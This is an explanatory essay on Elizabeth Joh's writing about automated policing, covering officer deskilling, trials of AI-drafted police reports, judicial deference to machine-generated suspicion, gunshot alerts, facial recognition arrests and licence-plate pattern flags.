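# Elizabeth Joh's "Automated Policing" (2018)

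## What the essay says

Elizabeth Joh's *Automated Policing*, published in the Ohio State Journal of Criminal Law in 2018, is a five-page essay about a future in which machines do much of the ordinary work of American police. Joh teaches law at the University of California, Davis, and has written about policing and technology for most of her career. Her publications, listed in UC Davis School of Law's *Elizabeth E. Joh*, range from private policing in the mid-2000s through DNA collection to police robots and prediction software. In 2016 she spoke about "automated suspicion" at a Harvard symposium, according to Choi's (2016) *HLPR 2016 Symposium Day 1*.

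The essay came out of a round table on big data and criminal law at Ohio State's Moritz College of Law. "Big data" here means very large stores of digital records that software can search for patterns. Among the other contributors, Ferguson (2018), in *Illuminating Black Data Policing*, wrote about transparency, biased data and unsettled constitutional law, and Henderson (2017), in *Criminal Justice Big Data Rules*, drew up rules for governments that want to use big data tools.

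### The legal setting

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and even making someone stop on the sidewalk can be a seizure. How much justification an officer needs depends on what the officer intends to do. A brief stop, called a Terry stop after a 1968 Supreme Court case, requires reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts and more than a hunch. An arrest, a search or a warrant generally requires probable cause, which is a higher standard, though neither standard is defined numerically.

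In an everyday case, an officer who suspects a driver of breaking the law may stop the driver, and the stop sometimes leads to a search or an arrest, as Joh explained in her 2019 article *Automated Seizures*. The law assumes that a person forms this suspicion. Joh was already considering whether software may do part of that work in 2013, when she wrote that nobody yet knew if prediction tools were constitutional and that defendants would almost certainly challenge them (quoted in UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Publishes Essay on 'Big Data' and Policing*).

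It also matters to Joh's argument that the United States has no single police force. The 2008 census she cites counted 17,985 state and local law enforcement agencies, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541. About two thirds of these were local police departments and another 17 percent were sheriffs' offices, according to the Office of Justice Programs' summary of the 2018 census. Local budgets, politics and priorities shape what each agency does, so automation would arrive through thousands of separate decisions.

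### Why policing seems safe from automation

Joh begins by observing that people tend to name truck drivers when asked whose jobs machines will take. Hardly anyone names police officers, because their work seems to require social skill and quick adjustment to messy situations. She argues that this belief holds up only if one pictures the police as crime fighters.

Studies going back more than fifty years found that patrol officers seldom make arrests and spend only a small part of a shift enforcing the law. Joh quotes the criminologist David Bayley, who described them waiting for dispatchers, supervisors, ambulances and tow trucks. Another criminologist, Richard Ericson, had stressed the boredom of patrol in 1982. Officers spend much of the remaining time settling disputes without invoking the law, directing traffic, attending accidents, giving medical aid and driving around. Joh returned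 to the gap between how people imagine the job and what it involves in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019).

Joh then discusses a study that is awkward for her argument, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which she cites in the version a journal published in 2017. It ranked 702 US occupations by how likely computers were to take them over. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a classifier on those labels, using nine measures of what each job demands, including manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. The classifier gave every occupation a probability of automation, and they called anything above 0.7 high risk. Security guards scored 0.84, while police patrol officers scored 0.098, the 167th lowest on the list.

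Joh reports this difference in a footnote and does not dispute it. She responds that police work is too similar to private security and soldiering to escape what happens to them. She makes the point in one sentence, but the studies of patrol support it, since officers spend much of a shift waiting, watching and driving around, as guards do.

Joh could have drawn more support from the ranking than she does. Frey and Osborne labelled an occupation automatable only if they judged that machines could do all of its tasks, so machines could still take over a good part of a patrol officer's job despite its low score. Some narrower jobs close to police work also score much higher, with parking enforcement workers at 0.84, the same as guards, and transit and railroad police at 0.57.

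Some of the service work that Joh contrasts with the crime-fighting picture of police isn't routine. Calming a quarrel requires negotiation and persuasion, and first aid requires caring for another person. Frey and Osborne counted these abilities among the hardest to automate. Showing that officers rarely fight crime is therefore not enough to show that machines could replace them. The argument works for waiting, watching and handling traffic, but it is much weaker for domestic quarrels.

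That barrier may be lower now. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a study in which several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against about 56 percent for people, though a written test is quite different from work in a kitchen. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets say Oxford experts*, the two Oxford researchers behind the ranking expected in 2023 that AI would make in-person communication skills more valuable.

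The ranking has worked less well as a forecast of job losses. Joh opens with the estimate that nearly half of US jobs are at high risk within twenty years. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compared such predictions with employment data for 2010 to 2023 and found little sign of mass displacement. Broady and colleagues matched 70 occupations to their scores and tracked employment in them from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the middle group, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk group. Within the high-risk group, the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent, while the number of industrial truck and tractor operators rose by 28 percent. The pandemic makes these figures harder to interpret, and neither guards nor patrol officers are among the 70 occupations. Broady and colleagues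 conclude that the scores indicate which jobs technology may reshape but do not directly predict which will shrink. This does little to weaken Joh's argument, since she expects human officers to remain, in a changed role.

### The imagined future

Joh uses "automated policing" to mean a future in which the police rely on robotics, artificial intelligence and big data for a significant share of their everyday work. She expects it because digital data have become abundant, algorithms more sophisticated and robots more capable. She calls the essay a thought experiment, and it contains no new data and proposes no rules. She gives no date for this future, calling it only distant, "but not that distant", though she insists that some of it will come. Henderson, writing for the same round table, does propose rules, including that the decider should be human and that no significant technology should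 go into use without public notice and comment.

Her scenario moves three parts of an officer's work to machines, and they had not all travelled equally far by 2018.

Joh's account of identification is her most futuristic. Traditionally, she writes, officers rely on their personal knowledge of people and neighborhoods. In the future she describes, fleets of autonomous or semi-autonomous robots take over surveillance in the air and on the ground. They identify people by their faces or other physical features, and have instant access to many databases and unlimited storage. She names no department that worked this way at the time.

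Of the parts of policing the essay considers, suspicion was already the most automated. Joh writes that many departments used algorithms to forecast where crimes might occur, who was at high risk of committing or suffering violence, and how much of a threat a person on the street might pose. For examples, she cites her earlier article *Policing by Numbers* (2014), which describes Chicago's "heat list" of about 400 people and says New York's police wanted to hire 100 civilian analysts with backgrounds in mathematics and statistics. She then imagines the same kind of software "on steroids", making most or all of these judgments.

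Joh then briefly discusses private companies, remarking that many police are already "outsourcing" some of their suspicion determinations to the firms that develop the algorithms. She cites her separate work on these vendors in a footnote.

In *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment* (2015), Joh wrote that programs that alert police to criminally suspicious persons were not yet part of ordinary policing. The 2018 essay need not contradict this. A forecast that someone may be involved in a shooting, perhaps as the victim, differs from an alert that the person is committing a crime now, and only the alert looks much like the reasonable suspicion that a stop requires. But the essay groups forecasts about places, forecasts about people and officers' judgments on the street together as suspicion, which makes the automation of legal suspicion look further along than her examples establish.

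The only present-day fact Joh gives about enforcement is that the military, private companies and police departments already used robots. The rest is an imagined future in which self-driving cars have ended traffic stops as we know them, and with them most of the volatile and violent encounters between police and public. Armed robots deal with people in mental distress and crowds at emotional protests while their human minders stay at a safe distance. Joh bases this arrangement on military plans for human operators who each oversee a group of semi-autonomous machines. A person remains involved, but the essay does not specify whether the minder or the machine would decide to use force. A year later, in *Automated Seizures*, Joh no longer treated the car stop as a thing of the past and asked what stops would look like once people no longer drove.

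### The three questions

Joh first asks how to respond to deskilling, the loss of skills and knowledge that a job once required, after machines take over its tasks. Her example is London cabdrivers, who traditionally had to pass a test called "The Knowledge". Navigation apps have reduced the need for what it tested. A deskilled worker may keep the job but have little understanding of the system that now does it. For now, she says, prediction software exists alongside officers' own knowledge of people and places. She asks what would happen if software came to make most of the judgments, particularly to the professional model of policing, which she dates to the 1950s and calls the hallmark of most reform efforts. She also wonders whether departments could still attract educated recruits and how police unions would react. She offers no evidence that any officer had yet lost a skill.

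Joh next turns to judges, who tend to defer to the police, especially over split-second decisions, often on the grounds that officers are professionals with expertise gained from experience. That justification fits badly when the judgment came from software. Joh nonetheless predicts that courts will probably accept human judgments informed by automated tools, because probable cause and reasonable suspicion are flexible and ill-defined enough to allow it. She credits Ferguson with the fullest discussion of that position. Decisions that are almost entirely automated are a harder case. Courts would have to say whether such a decision is equal to, better than or worse than an officer's, and she suggests no test for the comparison. She also leaves open the wide range of cases between these two, such as that of an officer who simply stops whomever the software flags.

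The last question is how to evaluate effects that will be uneven. Policing differs between agencies and even within a single city, as Joh illustrates by contrasting Midtown Manhattan with Brownsville. She expects automated decisions to reach the most heavily policed neighborhoods first, because those places already receive the most officers, the newest tactics and a disproportionate share of enforcement. This extrapolation is plausible, but local budgets, which she also mentions, could have the opposite effect, since a wealthy suburb may be able to buy robots before a poor city can.

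Joh is most troubled by the combination of heavy policing with decisions that outsiders cannot examine. She writes that journalists and researchers had already found that seemingly objective algorithms can reproduce the biases of the engineers who designed them. Because police can take away a person's liberty, an error is also more serious than in many other uses of the same methods. Joh points to algorithmic accountability, the principle that institutions answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use. She quotes a statement by a computing society, which applies the principle even when no one can explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result. She adds that accountability also raises the question of how the people affected can see the basis of a decision, the data behind it and the chance that it was wrong.

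## Whether officers lose skill when machines do their work

A year after the essay, Joh took up its first question in a separate article, *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* (2019). In the essay she had raised deskilling as something to think about, but in the article she calls it inevitable, because departments already leave some of their work to software. She predicts that courts would have less reason to defer to officers' expertise, departments would organize themselves differently, and the public would have less contact with the police. This last concern replaces the essay's question about uneven effects among her main claims.

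### From metalworker to machine operator

Joh takes the idea of deskilling from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the drive for productivity turns skilled work into routine, so that workers lose their craft and employers can keep wages low and control them more easily. She illustrates this with an example from James Bright's 1958 book on automation. A metalworker who files a part by hand needs dexterity and technical knowledge. Once a machine does the filing, the worker becomes its operator and has less to think about as the machine takes over more steps. Her old skill fades, and according to Joh, she also fails to learn new ones.

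That last step is the easiest to dispute. An operator may learn other skills, such as setting up the machine, recognizing a bad part and working out what went wrong. Joh notes that scholars have criticized Braverman but leaves their criticism aside as beyond the scope of her article. This is a gap in her argument, because she needs to show both that officers will lose tasks and that nothing equally demanding will replace those tasks.

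### The tasks Joh expects machines to take

Joh begins with traffic enforcement. She imagines roads that detect speeding or a broken light and issue the ticket automatically. She expects drivers to resent a system that punishes every violation, and officers to object to losing a useful pretext for stopping cars. Since 1996, the Supreme Court has allowed officers to stop a car for a minor offense when they really want to look for drugs or guns.

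Enforcement against driverless cars has so far changed less than this. AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, allows an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule to send its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance from July 2026. The officer still has to spot the violation and write it up.

Joh quotes the head of a British review of policing, who thought an officer could spend 25 to 30 percent of working time on paperwork. An arrest can take several hours, and some officers consider this when deciding whether to make one. Joh then describes a driverless police car that collects an arrested person, tests for alcohol, scans for weapons, reads out the person's rights and arranges a lawyer and bail. Her evidence is a patent, which doesn't show that anyone will build the car.

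The two remaining tasks, identifying suspicious behavior and using force, are closer to the core of police work. Joh calls the first perhaps the key skill that people associate with policing. She adds VALCRI to the forecasting programs she discussed earlier. Police in Britain and Belgium were piloting this system, which searches millions of records and suggests how and why a crime happened and who committed it. Her examples for the use of force are military robots, which humans still controlled, and private security robots that customers could rent for about seven dollars an hour. She gives no example of a police machine that decides to use force.

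An officer who no longer drives people to the station loses very little skill. The prediction that officers will lose skill when machines do their work matters mainly for deciding whom to suspect, deciding when to use force, and writing reports. It is hardest to test for the two kinds of decision, but researchers have begun to test it for report writing.

### Fewer officers and more policing

More than half of local police departments employed fewer than ten officers when Joh wrote. She expects small agencies like these to keep a very small core staff to run automated systems. In large cities, she expects machines to replace many officers while policing grows, because each additional act of surveillance or enforcement would cost little. Much of this policing would be built into the streets, where residents may not recognize it as policing. Limited budgets and public hostility, which have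 restrained traditional policing, would then have little effect.

Joh reasons largely by analogy with the military, where one planner imagined a unit of 250 to 300 soldiers with several thousand robots. She also uses the analogy to suggest that the officers who remain may provide little real oversight as humans in the loop (people who take part in or approve the system's decisions), because they may be unable to tell when a complex machine they depend on has made a mistake.

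Joh expects police unions to resist automation. Federal labor law requires private employers to bargain over technology that changes working conditions, and police unions have already challenged new technology. In Massachusetts they objected to GPS trackers in patrol cars. In Chicago an administrative law judge found that the department had broken state labor law by expanding its body-camera program without negotiating. But these disputes concerned devices that monitor officers, and a union may be much less hostile to software that relieves its members of a chore they dislike.

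### What routine contact is worth

Joh's argument about trust begins with the history of police reform. By the mid-twentieth century, officers in many cities spent their shifts driving from call to call, at a distance from residents. Community policing, which arose partly in response to the unrest of the 1960s, asked officers to become a familiar presence and work with residents on local problems. Later research found that people are more likely to obey the law and cooperate with the police if they see the police as fair, and that fair treatment matters more than a favorable outcome. Officers can show this fairness in ordinary encounters, such as helping after a crash or answering a question. If machines take over these small tasks, the police have fewer chances to earn trust.

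This argument is in tension with the 2018 essay, in which fewer traffic stops mean less violence. Both can be true if some contacts build trust and others destroy it. The research Joh cites is about positive contacts, and a stop on a pretext is unlikely to be one of them. Her argument is therefore much stronger when officers are helping at a crash than when they are writing tickets.

Many in policing predict the opposite, that automation will give officers more time for people, a view Joh presents and then rejects. The US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) promoted AI report writing as a way to use officers' time in the field better. The police chief of East Palo Alto, California, whose department was eight officers short of its budgeted 36, told KQED he hoped AI report writing would let officers spend more time on the streets.

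Economic theory offers some support for this hope. David Autor, an economist whom Joh cites in a footnote, argued in 2015 that people overstate how far machines replace workers and overlook how often they make the remaining human work more valuable. An officer who writes less could spend more time calming quarrels and get better at it, so that one skill declines while a more important one grows. Joh doesn't answer this argument directly. It holds only if the machine saves time and the department uses that time for work with people. The second condition is far from certain, since Axon's chief executive told investors that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* He estimated that machines could do at least half of police work, which an Arizona sergeant called absurd.

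Other critics question whether officers have much skill to lose. The legal scholar L. Song Richardson complained in 2012 that courts defer to officers' suspicions without asking about the particular officer's training, experience or skill. Unless someone has checked how well officers pick out suspicious people, nobody can say that software would make them worse at it. This objection is a good one for judgments of suspicion but weaker for report writing, because a supervisor can compare a report with a recording.

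Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, defend human work on grounds that don't depend on officers having any special skill. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera can cover all three if it detects the car, looks up the owner and mails the ticket. But lawmakers wrote many rules on the assumption that police would miss or forgive some violations, so perfect enforcement makes the same rule harsher. Hartzog and his co-authors propose that whenever a government automates one stage, it should preserve or add human effort at another. They think a tedious task may be worth keeping because it slows enforcement down. They accept that automation can make enforcement more consistent and reduce biased discretion, so relying on human effort means giving up some of those benefits.

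### When software writes the first draft

The 2019 article mentioned that Axon, the largest seller of police body cameras, wanted to generate reports from recordings. Axon launched such a product, Draft One, in April 2024. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and the officer enters basic details such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. Draft One sends this and Axon's own instructions to a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4 in the version studied), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The model returns a narrative that runs from the background of the incident to the basis for suspicion or probable cause. Axon leaves gaps for the officer to fill and plants errors for the officer to remove, as a check that somebody has read the draft. The officer then edits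 the text and confirms under oath that it is accurate.

A transcript omits what the officer saw, such as a suspect sweating or repeatedly looking at a particular door, unless the officer mentions it aloud or adds it later. Officers in the first trial therefore learned to describe their actions and observations for the recording, a small example of the new skills that Braverman's account leaves out.

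Ferguson, the legal scholar whose work on big data Joh cites, wrote a paper in 2024 on what the justice system loses when officers no longer write the first draft of their reports. Mary Fan, who reviewed it in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, recalls that a few years earlier policymakers had debated whether officers should watch their own footage before writing, in case it altered their memory. Now a machine may draft the account before the officer does. Ferguson worries that the model will flatten the account, obscure the order of events or add a plausible detail that hides a lack of probable cause. He also argues that the burden of paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, which fits Joh's remark about the hours an arrest takes and resembles Hartzog's case for inefficiency.

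Fan raises the objection that officers were copying and pasting stock phrases long before AI. Ferguson accepts that many reports are mostly filled-in forms. For a routine theft, then, the software may replace little original writing. The loss would be greater in an unusual case, where the officer has to work out what happened and which facts matter.

### What the trials found

Adams and his co-authors ran their trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time from opening to submitting each of 755 reports. The main analysis found a saving of about 30 minutes per report, but with a standard error of 40 minutes, so it could easily have been chance. Without the longest 5 percent of reports, the Draft One group took about three minutes longer, which was also not statistically significant.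 An analysis on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values, was compatible with anything from roughly 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower. These results leave room for a modest saving, but not for the 82 percent in Axon's publicity, which came from an officer at a department testing the product.

The likely explanation is that the narrative is only part of a report, and many officers already used templates to write it. Officers also enter data on every person they spoke to and every item they collected.

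Later evidence points the same way, though the designs are weaker. Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and dropped it. According to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief reported no significant time savings, partly because officers had to review the drafts. In England, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a different tool, which drafts witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. It added an average of 18.5 minutes of work per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift. The tool was a first version, and the study wasn't randomized. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird suggest the longer calls may reflect more careful interviews.

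Officers' own impressions are a poor guide. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, Adams said that about half of the officers who used Draft One in Manchester reported that it had saved them time. The department decided not to buy Draft One, which was quoted at about 11 percent of the money left after payroll.

These results weaken the hope that AI reports will free officers to work with people, at least for the tools tested so far. Newer language models may produce drafts that need fewer corrections, but that wouldn't shorten the data entry. The results weaken Joh's prediction much less, because officers who check AI drafts have stopped writing their own, even if checking takes as long as writing did.

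### From writing to checking

The English evaluation comes closest to showing the change Joh describes. Officers who found writing difficult, including some with dyslexia, reported saving the most time, while skilled writers saved the least because they spent longer correcting the drafts. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect statements to move toward the average, with fewer poor ones and fewer excellent ones, and say the officer's role will have to shift toward review. This is an improvement for the weaker writers, which Braverman's account of decline leaves out.

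Checking an AI-written statement is itself a demanding skill. In one pair of statements from the same interview, the officer wrote that the suspect had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call. In the AI version, the suspect took the phone and disconnected the call. A tired reader could easily miss the difference, and it might matter in court.

In an experiment described in the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, Carnegie Mellon University researchers gave experienced officers prewritten reports containing invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers overlooked many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text and no real case was at stake, so officers might do better at work. The experiment shows that checking is hard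 even for people who can already write reports, but it can't show whether using the software had made anyone worse at checking.

Supervisors may not catch what officers miss. In a later experiment, Adams and his co-authors had 92 senior officers rate 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. When the officers guessed, they did no better than chance. Their ratings showed no overall difference in quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, a drop from about the 50th to the 36th percentile according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Accuracy was the only one of six ratings to differ significantly, which would be weak evidence by itself, but the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. The officers still approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22 percent.

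Two states, Utah and then California, have responded with laws requiring notice that AI helped write a report, as Ferguson described in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. California's SB 524 also requires the officer to sign a statement that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, so a defense lawyer could see what the officer changed. Adams would also require disclosure of the vendor's hidden instructions to the model, which California's law does not. None of these rules requires officers to practice writing without the software.

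Adams, a former police officer who has taught report writing, regards writing as a form of thinking and expects officers to remember less of an incident if they only review a draft. He recommends that they start with their own notes or dictation, let the software shape the text and then edit every sentence. This precaution is sensible, but it is based on his experience and on research outside policing. The trials of time saved and the tests of quality did not measure whether officers' unaided skill had declined.

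A study that could settle the question would have to run for at least a year. Researchers would randomly assign officers to use the software or to write their own reports. At the start and end of the study, every officer would take part in a staged, filmed incident and write a report from memory without the software. Assessors who didn't know the officer's group would compare the report with the film, looking for errors, omissions and the facts needed to justify a stop or an arrest. A second test, several months after the incident, would measure what the officer still remembered. The study should include new recruits as well as experienced officers, because a veteran may only get out of practice, while a recruit who starts with the software may never learn to write a good report.

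## Whether courts should trust suspicion that comes from a machine

Joh's second question is how much weight a judge should give a suspicion that the officer did not form. For example, a driver might challenge a stop that an officer made because a program flagged the car. This question doesn't depend on whether software makes officers less skilled, which nobody has yet shown, because even a skilled officer may act on a program's flag.

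### Why judges defer to officers

In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh traces courts' deference to police back to the rise of policing as a profession. The first urban officers started with little more than a weapon and a uniform, and a 1929 study of Chicago's recruit school found that no recruit had ever failed the course. By the mid-twentieth century, reformers had introduced standard recruitment and training, and judges had begun to treat officers as experts. The legal scholar Anna Lvovsky, whom Joh cites, found that lower courts did this before the Supreme Court did.

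The leading case is *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Detective Martin McFadden watched two men in downtown Cleveland take turns walking past a store window and looking in, about two dozen times in all. He suspected a robbery, stopped them and a third man, patted them down and found two guns. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, reasoning that it would have been poor police work for an officer with 30 years' experience of catching thieves in that neighborhood to do nothing. The Court held that police may stop someone when unusual conduct leads an officer reasonably to conclude, in light of experience, that a crime may be under way.

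Joh's next example is *Brown v. Texas* (1979), in which the Court described a trained officer who can "perceive and articulate meaning" in conduct that would look innocent to an untrained observer. The police lost that case because officers in El Paso had stopped a man in an alley for looking suspicious and could not say why he did. An officer's experience helps in court only if the officer can explain what it revealed.

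*Ornelas v. United States* (1996) also gives the police less deference than its reputation suggests. A deputy who had searched about 2,000 cars for drugs noticed a loose panel and a rusty screw beside a back seat, and inferred that somebody had hidden something there. The Court told appeals judges to decide for themselves whether such facts justified a search, while giving due weight to the inferences of local officers and trial judges. The legal scholar David Sklansky complained that this put officers on the same level as judges. But the deference to officers applies to what they infer from details like the rusty screw, and the judge still makes the final decision.

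In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), a magnetic sensor detected traffic on a back road in Arizona, and a Border Patrol agent went to look for the vehicle. He found a minivan and stopped it after the driver slowed down and stiffened and the children in the back waved in an odd, mechanical way. Each detail was innocent by itself, but the Supreme Court unanimously let the agent combine them in light of his training. A machine therefore already had a part in one of the main cases on police expertise, though it only detected that a vehicle had passed, and the agent worked out what that might mean.

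### Joh's argument and its weak points

Joh argues that courts defer to police officers because officers have trained judgment, and that courts will have less reason to defer as machines take over some of that judgment. She concludes that the presumption in favor of the police "should look different", but doesn't say what should replace it.

*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) made her starting point less secure. A deputy had checked a pickup's plate, learned that the owner's license had been revoked, and stopped the truck without seeing who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one. As *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* recounts, Justice Thomas relied on precedents that let officers make "commonsense judgments". He rejected the idea that an officer's inference must draw on police training, over a dissent by Justice Sotomayor. After *Glover*, a suspicion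 doesn't fail merely because no expert formed it. But a judge can't check a program's reasons for finding a journey suspicious the way any judge could check the inference in *Glover*, that people usually drive their own cars.

Other scholars besides L. Song Richardson question the expertise behind this deference. O'Rourke (2021), responding to Lvovsky's work, refers to considerable evidence that deference to the police lacks an empirical foundation. Joh's 2018 essay cites a similar criticism by Seth Stoughton, who noted that the Supreme Court often asserts facts about policing and then bases law on them. If these critics are right, automation would remove a justification that was already weak, and software would have to match only what real officers can do.

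The claim that machines take over judgment is also too broad. *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) separates the facts an officer has established from the decision that they add up to suspicion, which until recently only people made. Only tools that make this decision, such as software that searches government data for people likely to be committing crimes, threaten the basis for deference. Sensors and plate lookups don't, because they only supply facts.

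The last step depends on whether anything else could justify trust. Courts already accept suspicion based on the alerts of drug-sniffing dogs, which can't explain them. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court unanimously held that good results in a controlled training or certification program can be enough to trust a dog's alert, as long as the defendant can challenge the evidence. That case concerned probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion. Courts could also trust a reliable machine because of its record, and Joh's argument doesn't rule this out.

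Some evidence suggests that a statistical model could sort suspicions better than officers do. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff (2016) studied stops in New York for suspected weapon possession. They calculated that the 6 percent of stops their model rated most likely to turn up a weapon would have recovered most of the weapons. However, the model only ranked suspicions that officers had already formed, using what they had written down about people they had chosen to stop.

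The comparison with dogs also has limits. A trainer can test a dog by hiding drugs, but nobody can set up a similar test for detecting a "suspicious" road trip. Accuracy also may not be all that matters. Lvovsky (2021), in *Rethinking Police Expertise*, contrasts two views of police skill, as a professional virtue and as a professional technology. On the second view, a skill is like any other powerful tool, and proof that it works doesn't settle how freely the police may use it. Maneka Sinha, in *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, argues that judges should at least have to assess a technology's reliability before they call a search or seizure reasonable. This would be a modest reform, since *Harris* already lets defendants contest a dog's reliability.

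### What Joh finds in *Carpenter*

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of records showing where a suspect's phone had been, even though the phone companies already had the records. Most commentary concerned how revealing such data are. Joh (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Policing*, points to another theme in Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, the nature of the policing involved. She reads the majority as concerned with technologies that "do not just enhance human abilities", and sees in this the Court's first hints about police use of artificial intelligence, though she acknowledges that the majority never says so explicitly.

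Joh's reading of *Carpenter* gives judges a reason not to treat software as simply a faster officer. But the case was about obtaining information, and it doesn't settle what a judge should do when a program analyzes lawfully obtained information and flags someone as suspicious.

### Data and hunches

Andrew Ferguson is much more willing to admit data into the analysis. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), he points out that courts already work with rough probabilities when they consider informants' tips, drug-courier profiles and high-crime areas. Prediction software fits that tradition but also challenges it. In a 2015 article that Joh quotes, he went further and argued that if big data makes more information easily available, courts should require it as part of the reasonable-suspicion analysis. This could protect people as well as expose them, because an officer with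 a vague description of a suspect could check whether the person in front of him was elsewhere at the time of the crime.

Data could also make the analysis more exact. Joh lists this among the possible benefits of automation, since it might push the Supreme Court to reconsider its refusal to attach numbers to reasonable suspicion and probable cause. But a score looks exact even when it is inaccurate. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, an article about the US border, argues that prediction may improve accuracy there but could also dilute the standard, so legislators should limit it by statute rather than ban it.

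Craig Lerner argued in 2006 that an officer's hunch is not unreasonable merely because the officer can't put it into words. He was writing about people, but much the same applies to an opaque program, whose output may be correct even if it comes without an explanation. Anyone who accepts his argument can't reject software merely for being unexplained, but they can still ask for evidence that it is reliable. A veteran officer can point to years on the street, but a program would need a measured record of accuracy, which police have seldom produced in court.

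### Gunshot alerts

ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, uses microphones around a neighborhood to detect loud bangs. Its software estimates where the sound came from, and a reviewer at the company listens to it before police receive an alert. The alert gives a place and a time but doesn't identify a person.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), police in Peoria, Illinois, received ShotSpotter alerts and a 911 report of gunfire before dawn. An officer stopped a car as it drove away from the reported address. A federal appeals court upheld the stop two to one. The majority compared an alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that one alert would be enough by itself to justify a stop. It also relied on how close the car was to the shots in time and distance, the light traffic, the danger of the crime and the officer's experience with gun violence in the area. Chief Judge Wood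 dissented because nothing connected this particular car to the shooting.

Wisconsin's supreme court reached a similar result in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Officers arrived about a minute after an alert and saw one man, who sped up when he noticed them and reached toward his side. The court found that the alert and what the officers saw together created reasonable suspicion.

These cases fit Joh's 2018 forecast that courts would probably accept human judgments informed by automated tools. Judges treated the alert as one fact among several and kept the old framework. They didn't need to decide how often alerts are wrong. That matters because Chicago's inspector general reported in 2021 that police found evidence of a gun crime after fewer than one in ten alerts. The other facts also depended on the alert more than the opinions suggest. A car on an empty street before dawn is hardly suspicious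 without a gunfire alert there.

### Facial recognition

A facial recognition search compares an image, often from a security camera, with a collection of photographs and returns the closest faces. If the collection contains billions of photographs, it is likely to include people who look very much like the offender. The search will return those people even if the offender is not in the collection.

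Angela Lipps was babysitting at her home in Tennessee on July 14, 2025, when police arrested her for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on December 24. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Her name had come from a search of photographs scraped from the internet. The software's maker said its tool required independent corroboration by trained officers. Police acknowledged "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools.

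In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (September 2026), Vagle uses the case to argue that officers surrender their judgment to such systems. He draws on research into automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Studies of airline pilots documented this bias in the 1990s. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because its answers sound authoritative and its users can't see how it reached them. If he is right, human review of a system's answer should give a court little assurance, because the reviewer may simply be deferring to the system.

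The Lipps case is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because police made wrongful arrests on the word of mistaken eyewitnesses long before they had software to defer to. To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, researchers would have to give officers the same weak lead, telling some that it came from a computer and others that it came from a witness. Researchers also can't calculate an error rate from the known cases. Vagle cites an ACLU count of more than a dozen wrongful arrests by April 2026, but nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests or how many mistakes never came to light.

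Police often corroborate a facial recognition match with a photo lineup, but the cases show that this is weak corroboration. A witness may pick the software's choice because of the same resemblance that misled the software. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match. In a 2024 settlement with him, the city agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone, or on a lineup that follows directly from one without other evidence.

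Federal practice may be moving the other way. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, reports a statement by Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Thompson, immigration officials said an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, even a birth certificate, if a face-scanning app identifies the person as a foreigner. If that is accurate, the software now overrides human judgment, which is close to the fully automated decision that Joh thought courts would find hard.

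### Driving patterns

Automated license plate readers photograph passing cars and record the time and place of each sighting. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using software to search these records for "suspicious" travel patterns and flag cars for agents to stop. Laperruque describes similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin, and one in September 2025 in which an officer told a woman on a multi-state road trip that her driving pattern had been flagged. He also cites reports that a unit of the Department of Homeland Security selects drivers based on their financial activity.

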